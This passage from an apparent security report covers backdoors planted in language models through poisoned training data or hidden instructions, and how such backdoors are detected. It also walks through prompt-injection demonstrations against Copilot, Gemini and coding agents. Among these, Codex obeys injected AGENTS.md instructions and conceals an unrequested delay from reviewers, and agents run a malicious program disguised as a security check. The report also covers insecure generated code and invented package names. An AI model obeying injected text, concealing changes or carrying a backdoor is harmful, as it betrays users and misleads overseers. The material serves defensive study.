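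With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed. With 250, the increase was above 200 for all four model sizes by the end of training. According to charts published by Anthropic, it reached about 240 in the smallest model and 400 to 500 in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With 500 documents, all four finished between about 355 and 460. Training on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model did not protect the largest one.

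Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a partly trained open model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Further training on clean data alone slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

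They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar-looking one. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

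These results do not show that 250 web pages could make a coding assistant write insecure programs. A useful code backdoor requires the model to write a working program that fits the request and contains a particular flaw, which is more demanding than producing gibberish. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdooring code, which earlier work had found harder to achieve. It chose gibberish partly because researchers can measure it straight after pretraining, but can reliably measure vulnerable code only after fine-tuning the model to write code.

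Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Commercial coding models go through a lot of that training and are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises a similar objection to using the study as evidence for backdoors that steal data.

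*SilentCall* (2026) provides some evidence for more complex behaviour, from backdoors that make an agent secretly call a tool while giving the user its usual reply. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but once these outnumbered the harmless ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger. An attacker who adds too many examples may therefore expose the backdoor.

Anthropic also argues that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting any chosen text into the training data, rather than the number of documents, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned web page could make that page longer. That seems right for a company that selects its sources carefully, but it is less reassuring for a developer who collects code from any public repository.

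### Hidden rules in customised coding assistants

*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) presented ARIA, a red-teaming tool that writes backdoored instructions automatically. It needs only a description of the assistant's normal task, the kind of trigger and the hidden behaviour, from which an attacking model, GPT-4o, drafts the instructions and a trigger.

The target model tests each draft by auditing the instructions for signs of a backdoor and by performing the normal task under them, with and without the trigger. ARIA accepts a draft if it passes all five audits, its backdoor works on at least 80% of triggered inputs, and it does the normal task as well as honest instructions would. Otherwise the attacking model receives the results and tries again, up to 20 times. A search took between 5 minutes and about an hour and a half, and cost between $0.41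 and $23.21 in fees.

The targets were Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one task, the assistant looked for security flaws but called vulnerable code "safe" when the trigger appeared. In another, it wrote comments for programs and added a phishing link if the program used Flask, a common tool for building websites. In the other two, it wrote programs, and the hidden behaviour was to include either a *cross-site scripting* flaw, which lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers, or an SQL injection flaw.

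The table gives attack success rates. The last three columns show GPT-5.4 with a defence in place.

| Hidden behaviour | Average of four models | GPT-5.4 | ONION | Chain-of-Scrutiny | PeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls vulnerable code safe | 92.7% | 100% | 100% | 88.9% | 81.8% |
| Adds a phishing link | 94.5% | 100% | 85.2% | 77.8% | 85.2% |
| Writes a cross-site scripting flaw | 88.7% | 100% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 66.0% |
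| Writes an SQL injection flaw | 57.5% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |

As a control, Chen and colleagues gave triggered inputs to models whose instructions lacked the hidden rule. These models produced the attacker's output at most 7.5% of the time, so the rule accounts for nearly all of the effect. On three of the four tasks, the backdoored assistants also did slightly better at their normal work than those without the rule, probably because ARIA had refined their instructions, and this would have given a user who compared the two a reason to prefer the backdoored one.

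ONION looks for words whose removal makes a text much more predictable, which works against nonsense triggers but not against triggers that are ordinary programming terms. Chain-of-Scrutiny has a model reason about possible triggers and their effects. PeerGuard combines the opinions of several reviewers, though in this test one model served as all the reviewers. These defences missed between 40% and 80% of the backdoored instructions.

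Without an added defence, the instructions went undetected in the models' own audits 60% to 100% of the time. The test favoured the attacker, because ARIA had practised against the same models that later audited the instructions. A different auditor, or a person reading the instructions, might detect more of them. Each figure also comes from only five repetitions.

Results varied across other programming languages. GPT-5.4 wrongly called vulnerable code safe 84.2% of the time in Go, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4.8% of the time in C++. Some backdoors were also poorly hidden. On Mistral-Large, the flaw-finding assistant showed the hidden behaviour on 25.9% of inputs without the trigger, which users would probably notice. The researchers counted a generated program as a success when its code matched a text pattern for the flaw, which does not prove that anyone could exploit the flaw.

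Chen and colleagues did not publish any of these assistants, so it is unknown whether a real store would have rejected them in review. They suggest that platforms extract every rule of the form "if X, do Y" from an assistant's instructions and test the assistant on pairs of inputs with and without X. They haven't tested this defence, but it is promising because a platform can read the instructions, so it doesn't have to guess the trigger.

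### Backdoored image generators

A text-to-image generator can have a backdoor too. The trigger is in the written prompt and changes the picture, the reverse of the backdoored captioning model described earlier, where a trigger in the picture changed the text. Many generators use a text encoder E to turn the prompt into embeddings, which then guide a second network as it produces the image. An attacker can retrain the encoder into a new one, E′, with two aims:

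E′(prompt) ≈ E(prompt),  E′(prompt with trigger) ≈ E(attacker's prompt)

If the attacker's prompt describes a particular brand of soft drink, a request for "a bowl of fruit on a table" still produces fruit, but the same request with the trigger produces an advertisement for the drink. The trigger might be a foreign letter that looks identical to an ordinary one, so a user could copy it from a website of recommended prompts without noticing. An attacker can also fine-tune the image network on poisoned pairs of captions and pictures.

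Researchers have planted such backdoors in open image generators. The same two rates apply, but a person or an image classifier has to decide whether each picture shows what the attacker wanted, and can easily miss a subtle change such as a small logo. The backdoor changes only what the picture shows, so the file is as safe to open as any other generated picture.

### Searching for an unknown trigger

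A tester who does not know the trigger cannot try every possible phrase. Models have vocabularies of more than 30,000 tokens, so two-token combinations alone number over 900 million. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues developed a scanner at Microsoft that uses this tendency to narrow the search.

The scanner first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text from there, using 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often print complete poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for strings that recur in the outputs, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It adds each candidate to ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.

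A real trigger tends to leave three signs. The model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output differs from the usual answer, and the choice of tokens becomes less varied. The scanner measures variety as *entropy*. If the model gives each possible next token i a probability pᵢ, then

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that gives eight possible next tokens equal probability has an entropy of 3 bits. If the trigger raises one token's probability to 1, the entropy falls to zero.

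The scanner doesn't always need the exact trigger. In one small model, Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful answers. But similar-looking triggers mostly failed to activate the backdoors in the 250-document study, so an attacker can probably make a backdoor more precise by training it differently.

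In the developers' own tests on backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The detection rate is good, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the calculation used earlier for attacks that never succeed, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even a much lower rate would produce many false alarms in a large public repository. If 100 of 100,000 models had backdoors, a scanner with the same detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would find 88 of them and wrongly flag 999 clean ones.

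The scanner is also less suited to code generators. Microsoft says in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the method works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that backdoors that produce insecure code are harder to reconstruct because their output varies. The scanner needs the model files, so outsiders cannot use it on a commercial model they can reach only through an online service. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images.

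Even a good clue to the trigger may not activate the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of another detection method on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method found related phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the hidden output. The trigger also may not be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is scattered across a conversation, and one backdoor that appears only after the new owner fine-tunes the model.

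Triggers defined by meaning, such as "the year is 2028", are another difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did when they tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal calculations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Inspecting the model and comparing it with a clean one

Another approach is to look for the hidden behaviour in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A simple detector, or *probe*, multiplies a list of activations h by a fixed list of numbers u and adds up the results:

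score = u · h

A high score suggests that the input is about to activate the backdoor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) detected sleeper-agent behaviour this way, even though they built the probe from examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a probe could serve as an alarm while the model is running, but it is less useful for checking a model before release because it needs an input that activates the backdoor.

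Finding where a model detects the trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Removing other features that did control it could suppress the switch.

A tester who has a trusted copy of the original model can compare its weights with those of the suspect model. This shows what changed but not why. Tanveer compared three altered versions of a Llama model with the original, scoring each by how far its most heavily changed group of weights stood out from the rest. The score was 20.4 for a directly edited backdoor, 14.6 for one planted through poisoned data and 14.1 for harmless fine-tuning. The comparison flagged all three, and the score barely separated the poisoned model from the harmless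 one.

His scanner, which can work without a clean copy, had the same weakness. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". In this small test, only the "backdoored" label helped distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

A search for memorised examples can also miss a backdoor added by direct editing, because the attacker doesn't need to train the model on any examples. Tanveer ran a probe inspired by Microsoft's scanner on two of the altered Llama models. The target phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from the model trained on poisoned data, but neither the trigger nor the target text appeared in any of the 39 outputs from the directly edited model. These results cover only one model of each kind, but they are a good reason to combine several methods.

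None of these studies identifies a deployed code model with a backdoor deliberately planted in its weights. This is weak evidence that no such model exists, because the available methods detect insecure-code backdoors poorly. Models with planted backdoors are available to download, since researchers publish them for study. For example, the developers of Gaperon-8B, a general language model, planted a nine-token Latin phrase during pretraining. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the phrase makes the model switch from English to French.

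## Insecure code and invented package names in model output

A code generator can produce insecure programs even without a planted backdoor, because it may reproduce mistakes from the public code it was trained on. Its output may also include instructions to install a package that does not exist, and an attacker can then create a malicious package under that name.

### How researchers test generated code

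Most tests start from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, which is MITRE's catalogue of types of programming mistake. Researchers write a request that has an obvious but insecure solution, say nothing about security, and examine what the model writes. Suppose the request is for a Python function that looks up a club member by name:

```
def find_member(db, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
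    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

A functional test puts Ana and Ben in the database, searches for "Ana" and gets Ana's record, so the code passes. A security test searches for a text that contains a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the function returns every member. This is the SQL injection described earlier, and a parameterised query passes both tests:

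```
    return db.execute("SELECT * FROM members WHERE name = ?", (name,)).fetchall()
```

In an early study, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues gave GitHub's assistant Copilot 89 incomplete programs to finish. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers checked most of them with CodeQL, a *static analysis* tool, which searches source code for insecure patterns without running it, and inspected the rest by hand. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether anyone could exploit the flaws. The 40% figure, which people still quote, describes a 2021 product on tasks designed to invite mistakes.

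Static analysis can miss many weaknesses that manual inspection finds. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier test of Copilot in which CodeQL, a static analysis tool, found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of samples and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. The detector in Meta's CyberSecEval benchmark finds 79% of the insecure samples that people identify.

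Security scores alone can be misleading, because even a program that does nothing is secure. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, found that the technique with the best security scores often achieved them by breaking code that had worked. It recommends counting a program as a success only if it both works and is secure.

Several benchmarks now do this by running each program and attacking it. BaxBench has 392 tasks in which a model writes the server side of a web application, and its exploits succeeded against around half of the programs that worked. CWEval has 119 smaller tasks, each with a functional test and an attack. If b of the n programs that a model writes for a task pass both, the chance of finding at least one such program among k of them is

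1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. If 20 of 100 programs pass, the chance is 20% for one program and about 90% for ten. The first figure matters more to most users, who accept one program and would not know which of ten was secure.

### Results for current models

Santos de Moura and colleagues tested 32 models from seven companies on CWEval. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, for a total of 380,800. Among the companies' newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In total, 94% of Gemini's programs worked, so about 66% both worked and were secure.

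In every model family, the newest flagship wrote more secure working code than the oldest, but some mistakes have persisted or returned. Almost every model writes outside text into a log without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek also did worse than their predecessors on a search task, because their code accepted search patterns where the older models' code looked for plain text. An attacker can write a pattern that takes enormous computing power to match.

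The software library can affect the security of generated code more than the model does. When the task was to verify a digital signature, 73% of the working programs written in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The usual Python library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm, so nearly all the Python programs did.

Models do much worse on tasks taken from real vulnerabilities. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns 150 of these vulnerabilities into 450 tasks by removing the surrounding function, the whole file, or a large part of the repository. A coding agent must then rewrite the missing code from a description that doesn't mention security. The six agents tested produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at writing code that was both correct and secure, succeeding on 25.1% of tasks, while the other five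 succeeded on 16.4% to 24.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol's code worked but was insecure 13% of the time on CWEval and about 64% of the time on the tasks from Wu and colleagues. The choice of tasks is a likely reason for the gap. Wu and colleagues favoured difficult cases, and each of their tasks reproduces a situation in which human programmers had made a serious mistake, so the 25.1% is not an estimate of how much everyday generated code is secure. Longer programs don't explain the gap, because no agent's rate of secure working code was lower for large parts of a repository than for single functions.

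In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a feature that imports data from an uploaded archive. Its code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it read the files with a default setting that allows a file's contents to determine which kinds of object the program creates. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe setting and passed. In general, the agents did best on memory errors, which a careful programmer prevents with a check at that point in the code. They produced secure, working code in 34.3% of those attempts, but in only 0.7% of attempts where they had to decide which data to withhold from a user, because the request did not specify which data were private.

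Wu and colleagues also repeated the test with one added sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Works, no reminder | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, no reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

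The sentence is easy to add and helped three of the four models a great deal, so it seems worth including in any coding request. It barely helped models withhold private data. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which is a possible conflict of interest because Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and was then tested on them. It ranked in the middle, so any advantage was probably small.

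Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* gives a similar result. In April 2026 it listed the coding tool Cursor with GPT-5.5 as the most secure combination, with 84.9% of its code correct and 24.0% secure. Endor Labs sells code-security products, so it has a commercial interest in low scores.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers usually rely on other people's packages, which they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there under an unused name, and it can run code as soon as someone installs it. In *slopsquatting*, an attacker asks models for code, notes the invented package names in the output, and publishes malicious packages under those names.

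*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, reports the first large measurement of how often models invent package names. The study used 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Of the 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

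An attacker who registers an invented package name needs models to repeat it. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never returned in 39%. Most invented names were not shared between models. Only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one, so they were not mainly spelling mistakes.

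Commercial models have hardly improved since then. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did about as well as the commercial ones. The same 104 invented names appeared in the answers of all five models, so an attacker who registered one could reach users of several companies' models. The prompts may have been in the models' training data, which would make the rates look too low.

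Smaller open models still invent far more package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 24.7% of the Python packages that eight models recommended did not exist. The rate fell to 11.5% when the researchers gave the models relevant information from an outside source. Spracklen and colleagues cut one small model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by retraining it on valid answers, but its score on a test of ordinary programming fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

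### From an invented name to an infected machine

Churilov also found that of 2,282 package names that did not exist when the models suggested them, 25, or about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. One of the 25 contained malware, and npm removed it. Most of the others were published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers out.

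Churilov had accidentally exposed the list of names that all the models invented, so some of the names were public for much of that time. The public names were registered no more often than the rest, but the groups were so small that only a large increase would have shown up. Perhaps more worrying, the models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had previously found and removed malware.

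The malicious registration shows that somebody published malware under a name that a model had invented, but not that the attacker got the name from a model, that a programmer installed the package on a model's advice, or that the malware stole anything. There is less evidence about whether people install such packages. Spracklen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it and included it in their own software.

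A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. If 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1 in 2,282 of those names leads to malware, then about 1 answer in 76,000 would point to a malicious package:

0.03 × (1 / 2,282) ≈ 0.000013

This assumes that every name is equally common, but a sensible attacker would choose the names that recur most often. It also ignores that the package may be removed and that some users never install it. The risk from any one answer is small, but a popular assistant may answer millions of programming questions.

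In October 2025 the security company Koi Security reported the PhantomRaven campaign, in which 126 npm packages stole programmers' passwords and access tokens. The packages had over 86,000 downloads, and at least 80 were still active when the report appeared, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages*. One package, unused-imports, had 1,350 downloads in a list published by The Hacker News (2025). The name sounds like one a model might invent, but the download count doesn't show where users found it. The count also doesn't show how many machines were infected, because one computer may download a package many times and security scanners download packages to examine them.

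### What the usual checks catch

A human reviewer who knows SQL should notice the joined query in the club example, and so should a static scanner. Both have more trouble noticing a missing rule, such as one that stops customers from seeing each other's addresses, because every line may look correct. A second model can help. On 44% of the tasks, at least one of the six agents that Wu and colleagues tested produced secure working code, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. This suggests that the agents have different weaknesses, though Wu and colleagues didn't test whether one agent would notice another's mistakes.

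Reviewers can also miss a bad package. tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) gives the example of a 400-line change that adds the requested feature, passes its automatic tests and includes one new line naming a package. Someone has to look up that package separately. Automated tools may not help, since PhantomRaven's packages hid their malicious code in dependencies that most tools didn't detect.

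Checking that a package exists is not enough, because the attack works only after the attacker has created it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), an automatic classifier flagged 179 package recommendations from locally run coding models. Half were for packages that did not exist. The rest were for packages on PyPI with suspicious descriptions or other details, though at least one seems to be a legitimate Mozilla project.

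A list of approved packages is a stronger defence, because a newly registered name will not be on it. Spracklen and colleagues warn that such a list must be constantly checked and updated. The list should also specify versions. Endor Labs claims that 49% of the package versions that AI tools recommend have known vulnerabilities, although this too is a vendor's figure. An approved list would not stop an attacker who took over the account of a trusted package's publisher.

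These checks cannot show whether a flaw is deliberate, because accident, poisoning and injection can all produce the same insecure line. Even an exact copy of a known vulnerability is weak evidence of malice. Wu and colleagues examined failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability.

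## Demonstrations against assistants and coding agents

A model can write insecure code or invent a package name without an attacker's involvement. If it can also read someone's mail or run commands on their computer, attackers have a strong reason to manipulate it. Most of the public evidence on such attacks comes from *proofs of concept*, in which researchers show that a series of steps works on a named version of a product under stated settings. One working attack disproves a claim that the product's safeguards make it impossible, but doesn't show how often the attack succeeds.

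### An email that made Copilot leak data

To answer questions about a company's emails and documents, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches them for relevant passages and adds those to the model's prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An outsider can therefore get text into the prompt by sending an email. The security firm Aim Labs used this method of entry in an attack it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

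Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* (2025). The email contained instructions subtle enough to pass Microsoft's injection classifier. These instructions led Copilot to include a link in its reply with private data in the web address. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove such links, but it missed those written in a less common format. The victim would still have had to click the link, so the researchers used an image instead, which needed no click.

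If Copilot has found a message about an unannounced loss of 4 million dollars, for example, the injection makes it end its reply with an image whose address includes "loss-4-million". The browser requests the image as soon as it displays the reply, and whoever runs the server can read the figure in the server's log, even if the image doesn't exist. Microsoft had restricted the sites from which the page could load images, but the researchers found a way to send the request through a permitted Microsoft Teams address. The attack was "zero-click" because the victim only had to use Copilot.

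Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft completed its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said that no bad actors had accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI*. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but no public evidence contradicts it.

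Willison (2025) had already seen similar leaks in a dozen products. He blames a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant for company mail needs private data and can hardly avoid reading text from attackers, so the practical choice is usually to restrict how it can send data out. If Copilot's replies had never loaded outside images, the zero-click version of EchoLeak would have failed.

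Attackers can similarly use calendar invitations, because a stranger can often send one to anybody whose email address they know. In *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair hid instructions in invitations to users of Google's Gemini assistant. When a user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the instructions with the rest of the calendar. In some demonstrations it then operated lights, shutters and a boiler in a connected home. The researchers told Google about the attack in February 2025, and Google introduced new defences before they published in August. Google said that criminals had not used the attack.

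### Repositories that steer a coding agent

Coding agents can do more damage because they run commands. In June 2026 Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack on agents such as Claude Code using a repository that contained no malicious code. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, the repository had ordinary-looking setup instructions and a Python package designed to fail on first use. The error message recommended an initialisation command, which fetched text from an internet record controlled by the attacker and ran it.

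The agent treated the error as a normal setup problem and ran the recommended command, which gave the attacker remote control of the computer with the developer's privileges. A scanner or a human reviewer could have checked every file without finding the malicious code, because it arrived only when the command ran, though either might have flagged a script that runs whatever it downloads.

The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack aimed at people who use agents to look for security problems. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the institute, a US research organisation, published the brief on 8 July 2026. They added a malicious program to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up geographical locations, along with harmless code that appeared to be the program's source. They also added a script that started the program and a README note that recommended the script as a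 security check.

They then asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to test the library's security. Both agents read the note, inspected the files, judged them safe and ran the script. Claude Code was in "auto-mode" and Codex was in "auto-review", settings in which a classifier decides whether a command can run without a person's approval. The agents' other settings were standard.

Khlaaf and Milanov developed the attack against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it also worked unchanged on Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, and Sonnet 5 noticed that the added files did not belong to the original library, but both models ran the program anyway. The researchers repeated the attack many times but give no success rate, so it is unclear how often an agent would refuse.

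The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, had earlier added an instruction for agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected and stopped this cruder injection, but other agents did not. The AI Now Institute avoided direct orders and made running the program look like part of the task the user had requested. It contacted Anthropic and OpenAI even though their disclosure policies did not cover the attack.

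NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack through AGENTS.md, a file where developers leave standing instructions for coding agents, such as coding conventions. NVIDIA's red team wrote a malicious package in the programming language Go, used it in a small program that printed a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting. When the package's code ran, it detected that it was in a Codex environment and replaced AGENTS.md with its own instructions.

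Codex followed the instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It also inserted a comment to stop other models from mentioning the delay when they summarised the change. Its pull request, a proposed change that other developers review before accepting it, was supposed to describe only the new greeting. Codex had no internet access during the test. According to the AI-generated summary of NVIDIA's post, OpenAI acknowledged the finding but concluded that it added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency (an outside package that a program relies on).

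In all three demonstrations the attacker used written words. The hidden image text in DeepKeep's InkJect could play the same part in a repository.

### Plugin4Shell

*Plugins* give a coding agent new tools or abilities. A marketplace may review one version of a plugin and *pin* it by recording its hash, a 40-character string that identifies an exact snapshot of the code. The agent should install only that snapshot, even if the owner later publishes a new version.

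On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR showed in *Plugin4Shell* that four agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned version but never checked which version they had received. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that git, the program that fetches the code, may instead choose a *branch*, a separate line of development, whose name is identical to the pinned hash. A malicious owner can therefore put different code in such a branch and make it the repository's default. The agent installs that code and reports that it has installed the approved version. Gemini CLI had a different weakness with the same result. The fix is one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ.

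Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. When a marketplace approves and pins a new version, an attacker can substitute malicious code on computers that already have the plugin, with no action from the user. The attacker may have published a useful plugin and waited for people to install it, or taken over someone else's repository. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), a plugin that AIR built in earlier research had reached more than 26,000 agents before its removal. This makes it plausible that an attacker could build up many users before attacking, but AIR did not run Plugin4Shell against those users.

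The attack also depends on where the plugin's code is stored. GitHub rejects branch names that look like full hashes, while Bitbucket and privately run git servers allow them. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub cited this restriction in its response about Copilot, and that the researchers replied that Copilot also supports repositories on other hosts. An attacker therefore may not be able to reach all of the "millions of agents" that AIR says are affected. AIR sells products that it says protected its customers from the flaw.

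AIR had working attacks on all four agents in May 2026 and told the companies in June. Anthropic fixed the flaw with Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI with Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot when AIR published. Google is retiring Gemini CLI instead of repairing it and advises users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity.

The model makes no decision in Plugin4Shell, so it is not a prompt injection, and making the model more resistant to hostile text would not help.

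| Demonstration | Entry point | Permission needed | User action | Result | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Copilot reads private data and its replies load images | Uses Copilot | Data reach the attacker | Microsoft fixed it in May 2025 |
| Calendar invitations | Invitation | Gemini reads the calendar and controls devices | Asks about events | Devices in the home operate | Google added defences |
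| 0DIN | Setup instructions and an error message | Agent runs commands and reaches the internet | Asks the agent to set up a project | Attacker controls the computer | None reported |
| AI Now | README file | A classifier approves commands | Asks for a security test | Attacker's program runs | None reported |
| AGENTS.md | Malicious package | Package writes files and the agent edits code | Asks for a small change | Agent adds an unrequested change and conceals it | OpenAI saw little added risk |
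| Plugin4Shell | Plugin's repository | Plugin is installed and, for the zero-click version, updates automatically | None after installation | Attacker's code runs with the user's access | Anthropic and OpenAI fixed it; Microsoft had not; Google is retiring its agent |

### What an agent adds to untrusted code

OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA rests on the sensible principle that an attack matters only if it gives attackers something they did not already have. NVIDIA's package was already running inside the greeting program, so it could have caused the five-minute delay itself. It could also write files in the project, so it could probably have edited the program without Codex.

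The agent mainly helped to hide the change. If the package had edited the program directly, the developer might have wondered why an unrelated line had appeared. Codex instead put the line in a pull request it had written for a legitimate task. A reviewer who reads the changed code will see the delay in either case, so the added risk depends on how many reviewers rely on the summary instead of reading the code, and NVIDIA did not measure that. OpenAI's reply seems mostly right for this example.

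A malicious package can do more harm by changing a coding agent's instructions if the agent has permissions that the package lacks. For example, a package confined to a container with no internet access cannot send anything out, but an agent working in the same container may be allowed to submit a pull request. Through the agent, the package could get its code or stolen data into that request, and from there into a shared repository.

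OpenAI's argument does not apply to the AI Now Institute's attack. The user asked for a code review, and the agent ran the malicious program to carry it out, although nothing in geopy itself called that program. A person could have read every file without running the program. In EchoLeak, the attacker had no code on the victim's computer and relied entirely on Copilot's access to private data.

0DIN's demonstration lies between these cases. A human developer who followed the setup instructions and then the error message would have run the same command, and many people copy commands from error messages. But an agent may work through the steps faster and without anyone watching.

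Researchers could test OpenAI's argument by repeating each attack with an ordinary script in place of the model. If the script only installed the project's dependencies and built the project, NVIDIA's package could still do most of its damage, but the malicious program added to geopy would never start. In Plugin4Shell, the fault lies in the installation software, because an ordinary installer missing the same check would be just as vulnerable. Few published demonstrations include such a control, although it would show how much of the risk comes from the model.

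### Attacks by criminals

Criminals have attacked developers through their coding assistants, but the best-documented cases don't closely match the demonstrations. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) summarises a case that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked an active coding-assistant session at a software company, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. The package stole access tokens and source code, and the attacker then released a worm in the company's repositories. Because the attacker already controlled the session, the case resembles a stolen account at least as much as a prompt injection.

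Attackers also publish malicious *skills*, which are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In a campaign called ClawHavoc, the instructions in such skills directed agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Trent cites a study by the security company Snyk in which about 13.4% of skills had at least one critical issue, and a later analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 (about 0.16%) as malicious. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Snyk's count includes exposed secrets, which may be honest mistakes, while the later analysis counts only confirmed malicious skills and may have missed others.

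### Sandboxes and network limits

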